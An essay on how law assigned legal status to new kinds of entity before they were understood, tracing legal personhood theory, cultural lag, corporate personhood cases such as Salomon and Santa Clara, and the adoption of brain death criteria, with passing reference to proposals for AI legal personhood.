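# How law has dealt with new kinds of entity before they were understood, and what this suggests about the timing of AI rules

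## What a legal person is, and why law is expected to arrive late

A legal person can hold rights and bear duties in its own name. It can own a house, sign a contract, sue and be sued. In modern legal systems, every human being is a legal person from birth. Companies, states and municipalities are legal persons too, and a few countries have extended personhood to rivers. A legal status is the set of rights, duties and protections that the law attaches to a kind of thing, and it can fall well short of personhood, as it does for farm animals and listed buildings.

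Judges and legislators have several times had to choose a legal status for something new before anyone agreed what it was. They did so for business corporations, for patients whose hearts kept beating after their brains had stopped working, for human embryos in laboratory dishes, and recently for AI systems. Most people, however, expect law to lag behind new developments.

### Natural and juristic persons

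Jurists divide legal persons into natural and juristic persons. A natural person is a human being as recognized by law. A juristic person, usually called an "artificial person" in older books, is a non-human holder of rights or duties, and the company is the usual example. Visa Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) adds a distinction among human beings. Adults of sound mind are active legal persons, who manage their own affairs and are responsible for what they do. Infants are passive legal persons, who have rights that somebody else has to administer.

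A company can sue without having a mind that can feel wronged, though many people find this odd. A lawsuit needs a name to put on the claim, assets to which damages can be added, and somebody with authority to instruct the lawyers. Kurki calls this sort of arrangement a legal platform, meaning a named set of connected rights and duties that is separate from other sets. Suppose that Mary owns a company, Mary Inc. If Mary Inc. fails, its creditors cannot take Mary's personal assets. If Mary goes bankrupt, her creditors can usually get at Mary Inc., because she owns it. She can also sell Mary Inc. to a stranger, which she cannot do with the legal identity she acquired at birth.

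Some philosophers, Christian List and Philip Pettit among them, do argue that organised groups are persons in a fuller sense. No court has to settle that question before letting Mary Inc. recover a debt. (Constitutional rights for companies are a harder matter, and one on which American courts got ahead of any agreed theory.)

### The orthodox view and the bundle view

In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) finds the standard definition of a legal person in the work of two early twentieth-century jurists, John Chipman Gray and John Salmond. Salmond defined a person as "any being whom the law regards as capable of rights or duties". On this view, which Kurki has named the orthodox view, a single right or duty is enough, and an entity does not need reason, feeling or human shape. If a legislature gave legal duties to elephants or computers, they would be legal persons.

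Under Salmond's definition, a person must be capable of rights or duties, but not necessarily both. In 2014 a New York appeal court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person, partly on the ground that a person must be able to bear duties as well as hold rights. Babies bear no duties either, yet the same courts have no doubt that they are persons. Liebman calls such decisions internally inconsistent, which seems right.

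Kurki proposes a different account, the bundle view. Lawyers commonly explain ownership as a bundle of separate powers and protections (to use a thing, to sell it, to keep others off it), and somebody can hold some of these without the rest. Kurki argues that legal personhood likewise consists of separable "incidents", and that a legal person is something that holds a large enough cluster of them. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. Four familiar cases compare as follows on six of the more important incidents.

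| Incident | Adult | Infant | Company | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life and body | Strong | Strong | Has no body | Some, through cruelty laws |
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely, through pet trusts |
| Freedom from being property | Yes | Yes | No, it has owners | No |
| Suing in court | Yes | Through a representative | Through its officers | Generally no |
| Making contracts | Yes | Through a representative | Through its officers | No |
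| Liability for wrongs | Yes | Generally no | Yes | No |

The orthodox view and the bundle view disagree about whether a dog is a legal person. Most legal systems forbid cruelty to dogs. On the interest theory of rights, this gives a dog a right, because a right exists wherever one party's duty serves another's interests, and a dog has an interest in not suffering. On the orthodox view, having that right makes the dog a legal person. American courts, however, have repeatedly held that chimpanzees, elephants and whales are not legal persons. A defender of the orthodox view can instead adopt the will theory, on which a right is the power to enforce or waive somebody else's duty. Dogs lack that power, so they have no rights and are not persons. But newborn babies lack it too, so the same reasoning would exclude them. The bundle view avoids this problem because a dog holds only one or two of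 the incidents of legal personhood, while a baby holds all the passive ones, so the baby is a person and the dog is not.

The drawback is that nobody can say exactly how many incidents are enough for legal personhood, and Kurki concedes that the orthodox view is simpler and draws a clearer line. One reviewer, Raffael Fasel, has suggested keeping the orthodox formula but counting only fundamental rights.

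The bundle view is much more useful for describing what a particular law did, though, because lawmakers do assign rights and duties piecemeal. Enslaved people in the United States, for example, were property, and for most purposes not persons. Yet in 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a statute against stealing mail, so that a court could punish her. Liebman describes the result as all of the burdens of personhood and none of its benefits. Asking only whether she was a legal person would miss most of what happened to her, and the same is true in less terrible cases. In what follows, "legal person" keeps its broad orthodox meaning, but the question about any new status is which rights and duties came with it.

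### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the classic statement of the idea that law arrives late. He divided culture into material things, such as machines, buildings and raw materials, and what he called adaptive culture, the customs, institutions and laws people use to live with those things. He argued that material conditions usually change first and that adaptive culture follows after a delay, sometimes of many years, which he called cultural lag. During that delay, people suffer from arrangements that suited earlier conditions.

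Ogburn's main example was compensation for injured workers in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence, under which whoever was at fault paid, worked reasonably well. Factories and railways caused many more accidents. Meanwhile, the courts developed strong defences for employers, who could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had also been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's negligence. Laws that entitled injured workers to more or less automatic compensation, without a lawsuit over fault, came much later. No general state scheme was in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 states had one by 1921. Ogburn dated the change in material conditions to between 1850 and 1870 and the legal adjustment to about 1915, a lag of 45 to 65 years.

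The evidence for the end date is solid enough, but the evidence for the starting date is much weaker. Ogburn had no accident statistics for 1870, so he estimated 3,500 deaths that year by applying a death rate based on 1913 figures to the male industrial workforce of 1870. He judged this enough to warrant compensation laws. He may have been right, but the length of the lag depends on his view of what the law ought to have been.

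Critics have long made this point. Heather Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds the cultural lag hypothesis unsound because, among other problems, it relies on selectively chosen examples, is hard to measure, and contains an assumption about progress. She also objects that its place in introductory textbooks gives it unearned authority. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, argues that it survived because talk of lag let social scientists look impartial while they took sides.

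Ogburn did not think that law must always come late. He allowed that a society might work out in advance how to adapt, but thought this would take a very high degree of planning and prediction. Law of the kind described at the start of this section fits neither case very well, because it came early even though the people who made it could predict rather little.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

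Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the legal version of this worry the pacing problem. In *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (ASU News, 2018), he defined it as the situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Ogburn's lag could in principle stay the same length, but the pacing problem is a claim that the gap is growing. Marchant argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked, agencies struggling to issue regulations, and litigation moving slowly. Some problems therefore fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules.

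Speed is only part of the reason law arrives late. Marchant also told ASU News that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies raise questions about privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that lie outside that remit. An agency may be able to test whether a product is safe but have no procedure for deciding what kind of thing the product is.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason in 1980 to doubt that legislating sooner would solve the problem of late law. Genus and Stirling quote his argument, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in its life, a technology can be controlled, but too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Much of the difficulty is political.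 *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology until some groups have an interest in keeping it going.

The dilemma implies that legislatures have a problem even when they act promptly, because they don't yet understand what they are regulating. Early legal answers face this problem. Rules can also become entrenched, much as technologies do. Once a law has given somebody a status, or a business a settled way of working, some people will defend it whether or not its original definition was good.

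Collingridge thought control was still possible. He recommended making choices that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and using designs whose performance suffers little from a mistake. A system of many small units, for example, is easier to change than a few very large ones with specialised and expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work. That neglect matters for early law, because his advice concerns how to act before the facts are known.

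### Telling early from late, and clean from unclean

Ogburn's trouble with dating when a law became necessary suggests starting instead from the event that forced a legal answer. This triggering event may be a case, invention, scandal or deadline. The time to rule runs from the triggering event to the first binding rule, meaning one that can be enforced by a court, a regulator, or a funder who can withdraw money. A committee's recommendation does not count until one of them adopts it.

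The time to agreement runs from that first binding rule until the people who deal with the new thing broadly agree on what it is, which may never happen. It is also easy to mistake fatigue for agreement. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart remarked in 1953 that many people thought the controversy over the nature of corporate personality was dead, but Kurki reports that philosophers and lawyers have since taken it up again. A valid statute does not settle the question either. A legislature's declaration that a river is a legal person can have full legal force while scholars, Kurki among them, still argue about whether the river itself is really the person or whether another description fits the arrangement better.

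Neither interval can be measured precisely. Historians choose triggering events with hindsight, and a technology can exist for decades before one occurs, so a short time to rule does not prove that lawmakers were quick. Measuring the time to agreement requires deciding whose agreement counts. And cases chosen because law came early cannot show how often that happens.

An early rule may still work perfectly well. Five signs suggest that it arrived less cleanly:

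- The definition fails on the next variant. In 1990 the US Congress tied a ladder of clean-air obligations to the existing limit for ozone, although the same statute required regulators to review that limit every five years. They changed it in 1997, the ladder no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.
- A court gives a ruling without reasons, so that later courts cannot tell how far it extends.
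- A higher court, or the legislature, stays or reverses the rule.
- The rule stays on the books and nobody uses it.
- The justification comes afterwards, from people other than those who made the rule, and may not be the one its makers had in mind.

Late laws can show these signs too. The compensation statutes Ogburn discussed were decades late by his reckoning, yet courts struck down the first ones in Maryland, Montana and New York as unconstitutional. Within about ten years nearly every state had a compensation law in force, so a reversal does not prove that the idea was bad.

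## Corporations: constitutional rights before an agreed theory

By 1900 a business corporation in Britain or the United States could own land, borrow money, sue, and fail without ruining its shareholders. In the United States it could also challenge a state tax under the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects "persons". Judges and legislatures developed these rules piecemeal over about a century, and the US Supreme Court extended the constitutional protection to corporations without giving a reason.

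### From charter to registration

Around 1800, founding a corporation usually required a royal charter or a special act of the legislature, which named its purpose (a bridge, a bank, a college) and set its powers. Incorporation was a favour from the state, which raised the question of whether the state could later change the terms.

In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature rewrote the charter that George III had granted Dartmouth College in 1769. It enlarged the board of trustees from twelve to twenty-one and renamed the college a university. The old trustees went to court. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the charter was a contract, which the US Constitution forbids states to impair. He also defined a corporation, in words American lawyers have quoted ever since, as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation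 of law", with only those properties that its charter gives it or that it needs in order to exist.

The definition fits poorly with the result. If a corporation exists only because the state made it, one might expect the state to be able to remake it. In his concurring opinion, Justice Joseph Story suggested that legislatures could keep that power by reserving the right to amend a charter when they granted it. States soon did this routinely, and so took back much of the protection the college had won for other corporations.

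Legislatures then stopped granting charters one by one. From 1811, New York let manufacturers incorporate by filing a certificate, and other states passed similar general statutes over the following decades. Britain allowed incorporation by registration in 1844 but left members liable for the company's debts. Limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they have paid or promised for their shares, followed in 1855. As safeguards, Parliament required at least twenty-five members and shares of at least £10. The next year it cut the required number of members to seven and dropped the minimum share price. The Companies Act 1862 kept the looser rules.

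### What Salomon's creditors lost

Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel, east London, for over thirty years and grown rich from it. Four sons worked for him and wanted a share in the business. In July 1892 he turned it into a company. The facts and the judges' reasoning are in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1896. The case is usually cited as 1897, the year of its law report.

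Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons took one £1 share each, making up the seven members. The company then bought the business for a little over £39,000, a price that Lord Macnaghten attributed to "the sanguine expectations of a fond owner". Salomon received 20,000 more shares, about £1,000 in cash, and £10,000 in debentures, which are loans secured on a company's assets. The rest paid off the old firm's debts.

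Then the boot trade slumped and there were strikes. Salomon gave up his debentures so that the company could issue new ones to a lender, Edmund Broderip, who advanced £5,000 against them. Salomon passed the money straight to the company, which still could not pay the interest. Broderip enforced the security in 1893 and the company went into liquidation. Its assets covered Broderip's loan and left about £1,055, but unsecured creditors were owed £7,733. Salomon claimed the £1,055 ahead of them because he still had the remaining interest in the debentures.

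The trial judge held that the company was merely Salomon under another name, acting as his agent, so he had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal called the company his trustee and thought the scheme contrary to the intent of the 1862 Act. The House of Lords unanimously reversed. Lord Halsbury thought the lower courts had been unable to decide whether the company was real. If it was, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it was not, it could not be his agent. Lord Macnaghten held that a company is "a different person altogether" from those who set it up, even when the same people manage it and take the profits.

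The table shows the financial effect of this. The first column assumes that Salomon never formed a company and that his business failed with the same assets, debts and secured loan.

| | Salomon as sole trader | Lower courts | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broderip's loan | Repaid | Repaid | Repaid |
| The remaining £1,055 | Unsecured creditors | Unsecured creditors | Salomon |
| The other £6,678 owed | Salomon owes it personally | Salomon owes it personally | Nobody owes it except an empty company |

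The judges thought the creditors had themselves to blame, since they could have looked up the shares and debentures in a public register, though Lord Watson accepted that creditors never do this. Salomon was not much of a villain either. He had put his own money into the company, and by the time of the appeal he was suing as a pauper.

Several of the judges doubted that Parliament had foreseen a company like this one. Lord Davey suspected a defect in the Act, and Lord Herschell suggested that Parliament would have set a minimum share price if it had foreseen such a company. Parliament had set one in 1855 and removed it a year later, so Herschell's point is less obvious than he implied. Lord Macnaghten called it "a great scandal" that debenture holders could take all of a company's assets, and wanted ordinary trade creditors to have some priority. Parliament did something similar in 2002,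 when it required liquidators to set aside part of such assets for unsecured creditors. The core of the decision has survived, and any discussion of companies run by software has to start from it.

### A dispute about railway mortgages

The American constitutional question arose from a tax dispute. California's constitution of 1879 let most owners deduct a mortgage from the taxable value of their property, but denied this deduction to railways that ran through more than one county. *The Uneasy Relationship* (Harkins, 2014) puts the Southern Pacific Railroad's mortgages at over $43,000 a mile, against a taxable value of $15,000 a mile. With the deduction, the railway would have owed nothing.

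The railway refused to pay the tax, arguing that it violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The Amendment was ratified in 1868, chiefly to protect people freed from slavery. It forbids states from denying "any person" the equal protection of the laws, or taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process. The railway therefore had to show that these protections covered a corporation.

The first test case came from San Mateo County. Stephen Field, a Supreme Court justice who also heard cases on circuit in California, ruled for the railway in 1882. Field reasoned that a corporation's property belongs to its members, who do not lose their constitutional protection by joining together. Much of this reasoning came from the railway's lawyer, John Norton Pomeroy, a friend whom Field had recommended to the company. In his 1868 textbook, Pomeroy had taken the opposite view, that corporate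 property is "entirely distinct from the property of its stockholders".

When the case reached the Supreme Court that December, the railway's team included Roscoe Conkling, a former senator who had served on the committee that drafted the Amendment. Conkling produced the committee's unpublished journal and told the justices that the drafters had changed "citizens" to "persons" to include corporations. The journal was genuine, but his story was false, because the equal protection clause had referred to persons from the beginning. The drafters also had an obvious reason to choose that word, since the Court had held in *Dred Scott* (1857) that Black Americans could not be citizens, while acknowledging that they were persons. Nobody seems to have raised corporate rights in the public debates over ratification either (Winkler, 2018, *How a farcical series of events in the 1880s produced an enduring...*,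 first published in The Atlantic).

Conkling's lie is the most famous part of the story but probably not the most important. Harkins finds no evidence that it influenced any court. The county's lawyers did not bother to answer it. The Supreme Court never decided the San Mateo case, which sat on the docket for three years until the county accepted payment, and the justices dismissed it in December 1885.

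### The remark, the fences and the headnote

A second case was ready for the U.S. Supreme Court, in which Santa Clara County sought $13,366.53 in tax for 1882. Field had again ruled for the railway in the lower court. Before argument began in January 1886, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations. According to the official report of *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company*, he said, "We are all of opinion that it does."

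In May, Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that California law left the fences beside the track for local officials to assess. The state board had wrongly included them in its valuation, and because nobody could separate their value from the rest, the whole tax was invalid. Harlan expressly declined to consider the constitutional questions.

This looks like avoidance. The trial court had found that the fences were valued at $300 a mile, about 2 per cent of the assessment, and the county asked the justices in its brief to just subtract that amount. Harlan thought the finding too vague to use, partly because it did not establish that the board had applied that figure to every mile. Harkins regards Harlan's objection as an excuse, and it did spare the Court from deciding a question it had already left open for three years.

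J.C. Bancroft Davis, who prepared the Court's decisions for publication, then wrote to Waite to check his note of the remark. Waite replied that the note was accurate enough and left Davis to decide whether to mention the remark, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question". Davis printed it. He also wrote a headnote, the summary that lawyers read first, which began by stating that the railway companies were persons within the meaning of the equal protection clause. A headnote has no legal force, as the Court pointed out in 1906 when a lawyer relied on another of Davis's.

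Field complained in a companion case that the Court had not ruled on the question. Yet within months Harlan cited Waite's remark in a dissent as settling the matter. In 1888 Field wrote for the Court, in *Pembina Mining v. Pennsylvania*, that there was no doubt the Amendment's "person" included a private corporation. His explanation was a sentence or so about associations of individuals. That year Justice Joseph Bradley, also writing for the Court, treated the question as still open. By 1889 the justices were citing *Santa Clara* as a holding, and they continued to do so. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), which struck down limits on corporate spending in referendums, the majority cited the page that carries the headnote.

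It took perhaps only seven years to get from the first tax suit to a rule that courts applied without question, but it is hard to say when anyone decided on that rule.

### Who used the Amendment

Corporations made heavy use of the Fourteenth Amendment. In *The Fourteenth amendment and the states* (1912), Charles Wallace Collins tried to list every case the Supreme Court had decided under the amendment since 1868, and sorted them by subject. He counted 312 cases on the rights of corporations and 28 on the rights of Black Americans.

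In 1938, Justice Hugo Black became the first member of the Supreme Court in decades to argue that corporations were not persons under the Fourteenth Amendment at all. He wrote in his dissent in *Connecticut General v. Johnson* that, of the cases in which the Court had applied the Amendment during its first fifty years, more than half concerned corporations and less than half of one per cent concerned Black people. William O. Douglas, then a financial regulator and later a justice who took the same view, wrote to congratulate Black on "a perfectly swell job" (Douglas 1938).

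The two counts agree on corporations but can't both be right about Black litigants, unless Justice Black was counting only some of the cases. Twenty-eight cases would be less than half of one per cent only if there were more than 5,600 in all. Collins's count is the better one to use, but it measures who appeared before the Court, and many of the corporations lost. Railways faced constant regulation and could afford to appeal. Black litigants usually could not, and by 1883 the Court had already read the Amendment narrowly in cases that mattered to them. The figures show how far the Amendment's use had moved from its original purpose, but not that the headnote caused the change.

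### Fiction, aggregate and real entity

The Court had several competing theories of the corporation and had been switching between them for decades. In 1809, to decide whether a bank could sue in the federal courts as a citizen, Marshall looked at the citizenship of its shareholders. In 1844 the justices abandoned that approach and treated a corporation as a citizen of the state that chartered it. In 1853 they again insisted that anyone who contracts with a corporation deals with natural persons, and not with "a mere metaphysical abstraction".

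Writers later sorted such statements into three theories. Under the fiction theory, which Marshall's definition in *Dartmouth College* seems to express, a corporation is a person only because the law treats it as one. Santa Clara County concluded from this that a state may give its own creations as much or as little protection as it likes. Under the aggregate theory, which Field held, a corporation is shorthand for its members, so taxing it unfairly means taxing them unfairly. Under the real-entity theory, organised groups have a life and a will of their own, which the law recognises rather than creates. The German jurist Otto von Gierke was its best-known advocate, and most English-speaking lawyers learned of it through the historian Frederic Maitland's 1900 translation of his work.

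Hardly anyone in America held the real-entity theory in 1886, when *Santa Clara* was decided, though later lawyers often read the case as an early victory for it. The legal historian Morton Horwitz argued in 1985 that the case rested on the older idea of protecting shareholders, and that the newer theory was read back into it once large companies needed a better defence. If he is right, the real-entity justification came roughly a generation after the rule.

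If a company's property really belongs to its shareholders, as Field's theory holds, then its debts should be theirs too, and Salomon should have paid for the leather. But the law in effect identified shareholders with the company when it claimed a constitutional right and treated them as separate from it when it owed money. There may be good policy reasons for both treatments, but neither the aggregate theory nor its rivals explains the combination very well.

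American judges did not worry much about which theory of the corporation was correct. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court gave corporations some protection against unreasonable searches but denied them the privilege against self-incrimination. It described a corporation as "an association of individuals under an assumed name and with a distinct legal entity", which combines the theory that a corporation is a group of people with the theory that it is a separate entity.

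The philosopher John Dewey thought courts could decide what rights corporations have without first agreeing on what a corporation is. In a 1926 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, he argued that in law "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. He thought it was a mistake to look first for some inner nature that all persons share, such as a will, and then ask whether corporations have it. He pointed out that over the centuries the fiction theory had served both those who wanted to restrain corporate bodies and those who wanted to free them, and that the real-entity theory had proved just as flexible, so neither theory could settle the dispute. Dewey wanted courts to ask instead what would follow, in practice, from giving a particular body a particular right or duty.

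This argument is persuasive about the history, and it explains how company law could work so well without an agreed theory. It is less helpful for a case like *Santa Clara*. Even without a theory of the corporation, a judge who weighs consequences owes the losing side a reason. Waite needed to say what the consequences of giving railways equal protection would be and why they were acceptable, and he did neither.

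### What corporations already had

There is a good case that the headnote changed little. American courts had read "person" in ordinary statutes to include corporations since at least the 1810s, and Harkins lists such decisions from more than a dozen states. The Supreme Court had done the same with a treaty in 1823 and a criminal statute in 1826. Congress included corporations in its definition of "person" in the Bankruptcy Act of 1867, a year after it approved the text of the Fourteenth Amendment, and in 1871 it adopted a general definition that could include them.

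Reading "person" to include corporations often burdened them. In 1818 a New York court used this reading to stop an insurance company from evading a ban on unauthorised banking by "persons". Corporations could already own property, make contracts and defend both in court. If the railways had lost in *Santa Clara*, their shareholders could have sued in their own names, as shareholders did in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the leading case on how far states could force down railway rates.

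Santa Clara County's lawyers agreed that corporations were persons, but denied that the Amendment gave them the same protection as human beings. On the bundle view, that dispute was about one incident of personhood, and deciding whether corporations were persons in general did not resolve it. When Davis wrote in his headnote that the companies were "persons", he appeared to settle a point that hardly anybody contested. Later courts took the headnote to have also settled whether corporations had the same protection as human beings.

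The right at issue was unusually valuable because it was constitutional. A legislature can amend a statutory definition it dislikes, as states did with charters after *Dartmouth College*, but it cannot amend the Constitution. If the justices had written an opinion on the question, they would probably have reached the same result, since Waite reported that they all agreed and Field was writing it into opinions by 1888. But they would have had to explain how far the protection went, and later courts would have had an argument to examine when asked to extend it to searches and then to political spending.

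### The conditions that courts cite

American judges have continued to decide which artificial bodies count as persons, and the legal scholar Nadia Banteka has examined how they do it. She searched federal and state case law from 1809 onwards for phrases such as "legal person" and "juridical entity", excluded cases about biological beings such as fetuses, and was left with 53 decisions. She then recorded every condition the judges relied on.

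The courts used 32 different conditions for legal personhood. The most common was that a statute made the body a person, which appeared in 47 per cent of the cases. The next two were that the body could sue and be sued, at 40 per cent, and that a statute implied personhood without stating it, at 15 per cent. Many conditions appeared only once. Courts at the same level relied on different lists in similar disputes and did not explain why.

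Some of the conditions are also circular. The ability to sue, make contracts or claim constitutional rights is supposed to follow from being a legal person, yet judges cite it as proof that something is one. Banteka suggests that this began with corporations. They were already trading and litigating when courts had to classify them, so judges treated these activities as qualifications for legal personhood.

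Banteka set out to test proposals for making AI systems legal persons. Scholars who debate these proposals tend to ask whether a system is autonomous, intelligent or aware, but courts almost never consider these qualities. Autonomy appeared in only one of the cases (2 per cent). Several courts mentioned that a body was made up of individuals, which is true of a company but not of a computer program. Banteka concludes that existing case law prevents courts from recognising AI systems as persons and should make legislators hesitate.

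The first conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. Fifty-three decisions are few for two centuries, most of them are recent, and a search for "legal person" will miss judges who, like Waite, addressed the question in other words. The frequency of a condition also doesn't establish its authority, since one that a single court stated carefully may bind more judges than one that ten courts mentioned in passing. The finding about statutes is better supported. When American courts have had to explain why an artificial body is a person, they have most often said that a legislature made it one.

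## Brain death: a new definition of death and the later search for its justification

Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, the brain, heart and lungs failed more or less together. When a badly injured brain stopped driving breathing, the heart stopped for lack of oxygen, and nobody doubted that the patient was dead. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe, so the heart, which has its own pacemaker, can go on beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. In 1959 two French neurologists, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described patients who had a pulse but no sign of brain function. They named the condition *coma dépassé*, "beyond coma".

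Whether such a patient was alive mattered legally because a human being's legal personhood ends at death. The estate then passes to the heirs, the spouse is widowed, and a surgeon may remove the heart. Within about a decade doctors proposed that these patients were dead, and legislatures soon agreed. Unlike the justices in *Santa Clara*, proponents of the new rule gave reasons for it. Those reasons have since been replaced at least twice, with little change to the rule itself.

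### The Harvard criteria

Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967. Other surgeons followed, and people asked whether the donors were already dead or whether removing their hearts killed them, as Robert Truog recounts in *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (Harvard Gazette, 2018). Early in 1968 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, persuaded the dean to set up a committee. Beecher had raised the idea the previous October, so the transplant probably sped up the committee's creation rather than inspiring it.

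The committee had thirteen members: ten doctors, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. In August 1968 they published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, which proposed this condition as a new criterion for death. It set out four characteristics:

- **Unreceptivity and unresponsivity.** The patient is totally unaware of outside stimuli and inner needs, and does not respond even to intense pain.
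- **No movements or breathing.** Doctors watch for at least an hour. If the patient is on a ventilator, they turn it off for three minutes and look for any effort to breathe. The patient's carbon dioxide must be normal at the start, after at least ten minutes on room air.
- **No reflexes.** The pupils are fixed and wide and do not react to bright light. The eyes do not move when a doctor turns the head or runs ice water into the ears. There is no blinking or swallowing, and as a rule no tendon reflexes.
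- **A flat electroencephalogram (EEG)**, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, lasting at least ten minutes. This was confirmation, for use when a machine was available.

Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 32.2°C (90°F) and depressant drugs such as barbiturates, since either can mimic the condition.

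The committee gave two reasons for wanting a definition. Comatose patients were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs. The committee said much less about why these patients were dead. It wrote that an organ that has permanently stopped working "is for all practical purposes dead". This may show that the brain is dead, but it doesn't show that the patient is, since a living patient can have a dead kidney.

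The committee thought no new statute should be necessary, because American courts treated death as a question of fact and relied on doctors to answer it. This was optimistic, since in 1958 the Arkansas Supreme Court had refused to hear evidence that a woman had died in a car crash that left her in a coma for 17 days, holding that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead". The committee discussed the case and advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, since otherwise they would be disconnecting someone who, on a strict reading of the law, was still alive.

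Historians disagree about how much transplantation influenced the new definition. De Georgia, in *History of brain death as death* (2014), argues that it was not the main driving force. The report does put the burden of care first, and it advised that doctors involved in a later transplant should take no part in declaring death. But the committee included Joseph Murray, a pioneer of kidney transplants, and the dean objected to an earlier draft because it read as though the point was to obtain organs. It is clearer that the burden of care later lost most of its force as a reason for the definition. In 1968 doctors had no accepted way to withdraw a ventilator from a living patient. The *Quinlan* decision in New Jersey began to provide one in 1976 by letting a patient's representative refuse treatment. Hospitals could then free a bed without declaring the patient dead, but surgeons still needed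 that declaration before they could take a heart.

### From Richmond to Kansas

In May 1968, before the report was published, surgeons at the Medical College of Virginia in Richmond removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall and had reached the hospital about twenty hours earlier. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker's neurological state meant he was already dead. In *Defining Death Anew*, a history of these debates, Clinton (2025) describes this as the first time American law accepted loss of brain function as death. However, because it was a trial verdict, it did not bind other courts.

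By then Kansas had passed the first statute to recognise brain death, at the request of the transplant programme at the University of Kansas Medical Center. Loren Taylor, who drafted it, feared that a 1967 Kansas decision upholding the heartbeat standard left doctors legally exposed. The 1970 statute came less than three years after the Cape Town heart transplant and eleven years after the French description of *coma dépassé*.

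Beecher opposed such laws. He argued that when a situation was changing so fast, it was "not the right time for new and potentially restrictive laws". Taylor wanted the same practice as Beecher but thought that doctors already needed a statute to protect them from the courts.

The Kansas statute soon drew criticism because it gave two separate definitions of death, one based on circulation and breathing and one on the brain, and because it mentioned transplantation, which suggested that a donor might count as dead sooner than anyone else. In 1972 the lawyer Alexander Capron and the physician and ethicist Leon Kass proposed a model statute that did not mention donors. They distinguished between the basic concept of death, the general physiological standards for determining it, and the criteria and tests that doctors use, and they advised legislatures to set only the general standards. In 1975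 the American Bar Association proposed a definition based on the brain alone. Doctors pronounce nearly all deaths from the heart and lungs, so some states that adopted this definition had to add the old standard back.

### The Uniform Determination of Death Act

By 1980 the same patient could in principle be dead in one state and alive in the next. That August the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, published the Uniform Determination of Death Act, and the medical and bar associations dropped their own versions in its favour. Under the Act, a person is dead after either of two events:

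1. the "irreversible cessation" of both circulation and breathing, or
2. the irreversible loss of "all functions of the entire brain", with the brain stem counted as part of the brain.

The Act requires doctors to determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards" but doesn't define those standards. Clinton counts thirty-seven states where the Act is now law, and every other state recognises brain death in some form.

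The main argument for the new definition came in July 1981, in a report by a presidential commission on medical ethics with Capron as executive director. The commission argued that the brain integrates the organs into a single living organism, and that without a functioning brain, a ventilator is working on a collection of parts. It described heartbeat and brain function as two windows onto the same event, and said doctors needed to examine brain function only when a ventilator made the heartbeat an unreliable sign.

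Clinton shows that the drafters deliberately kept this theory out of the statute, because they wanted every state to pass the same law and expected philosophy to lose them votes. Philosophers and doctors disagreed about what death was. The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that a person dies when consciousness is permanently lost, even if the body still breathes. Paul Byrne, a neonatologist, thought nobody could prove that a lost function would never return, so only physical destruction of the whole brain would be enough to establish death. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues wanted the law to state that all death is brain death, with a stopped heart serving as evidence of it. The Commission took the middle position between Veatch and Byrne, and thought Bernat's wording broke with tradition for no good reason.

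### Bodies that did not fall apart

If the integration theory is right and the brain holds the body together, a body without a working brain should soon collapse, however good the care. In 1981 doctors saw roughly that, with the heart stopping within days. Truog told Medical Xpress (2018) that this was probably true then and "definitely not true today".

In 1998 Alan Shewmon, a paediatric neurologist who had once defended brain death, reported in the journal *Neurology* that he had found more than a hundred documented patients whose hearts had kept beating for over a week after the diagnosis. He had enough detail on 56 of them to analyse survival. About half lasted more than a month, four lasted more than a year, and one patient's heart was still beating after fourteen years. It stopped in 2004, more than twenty years after the diagnosis. In a later paper Shewmon wrote that such bodies can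 heal wounds, fight infections and run fevers. Children have grown and gone through puberty, and pregnant women have carried a fetus successfully.

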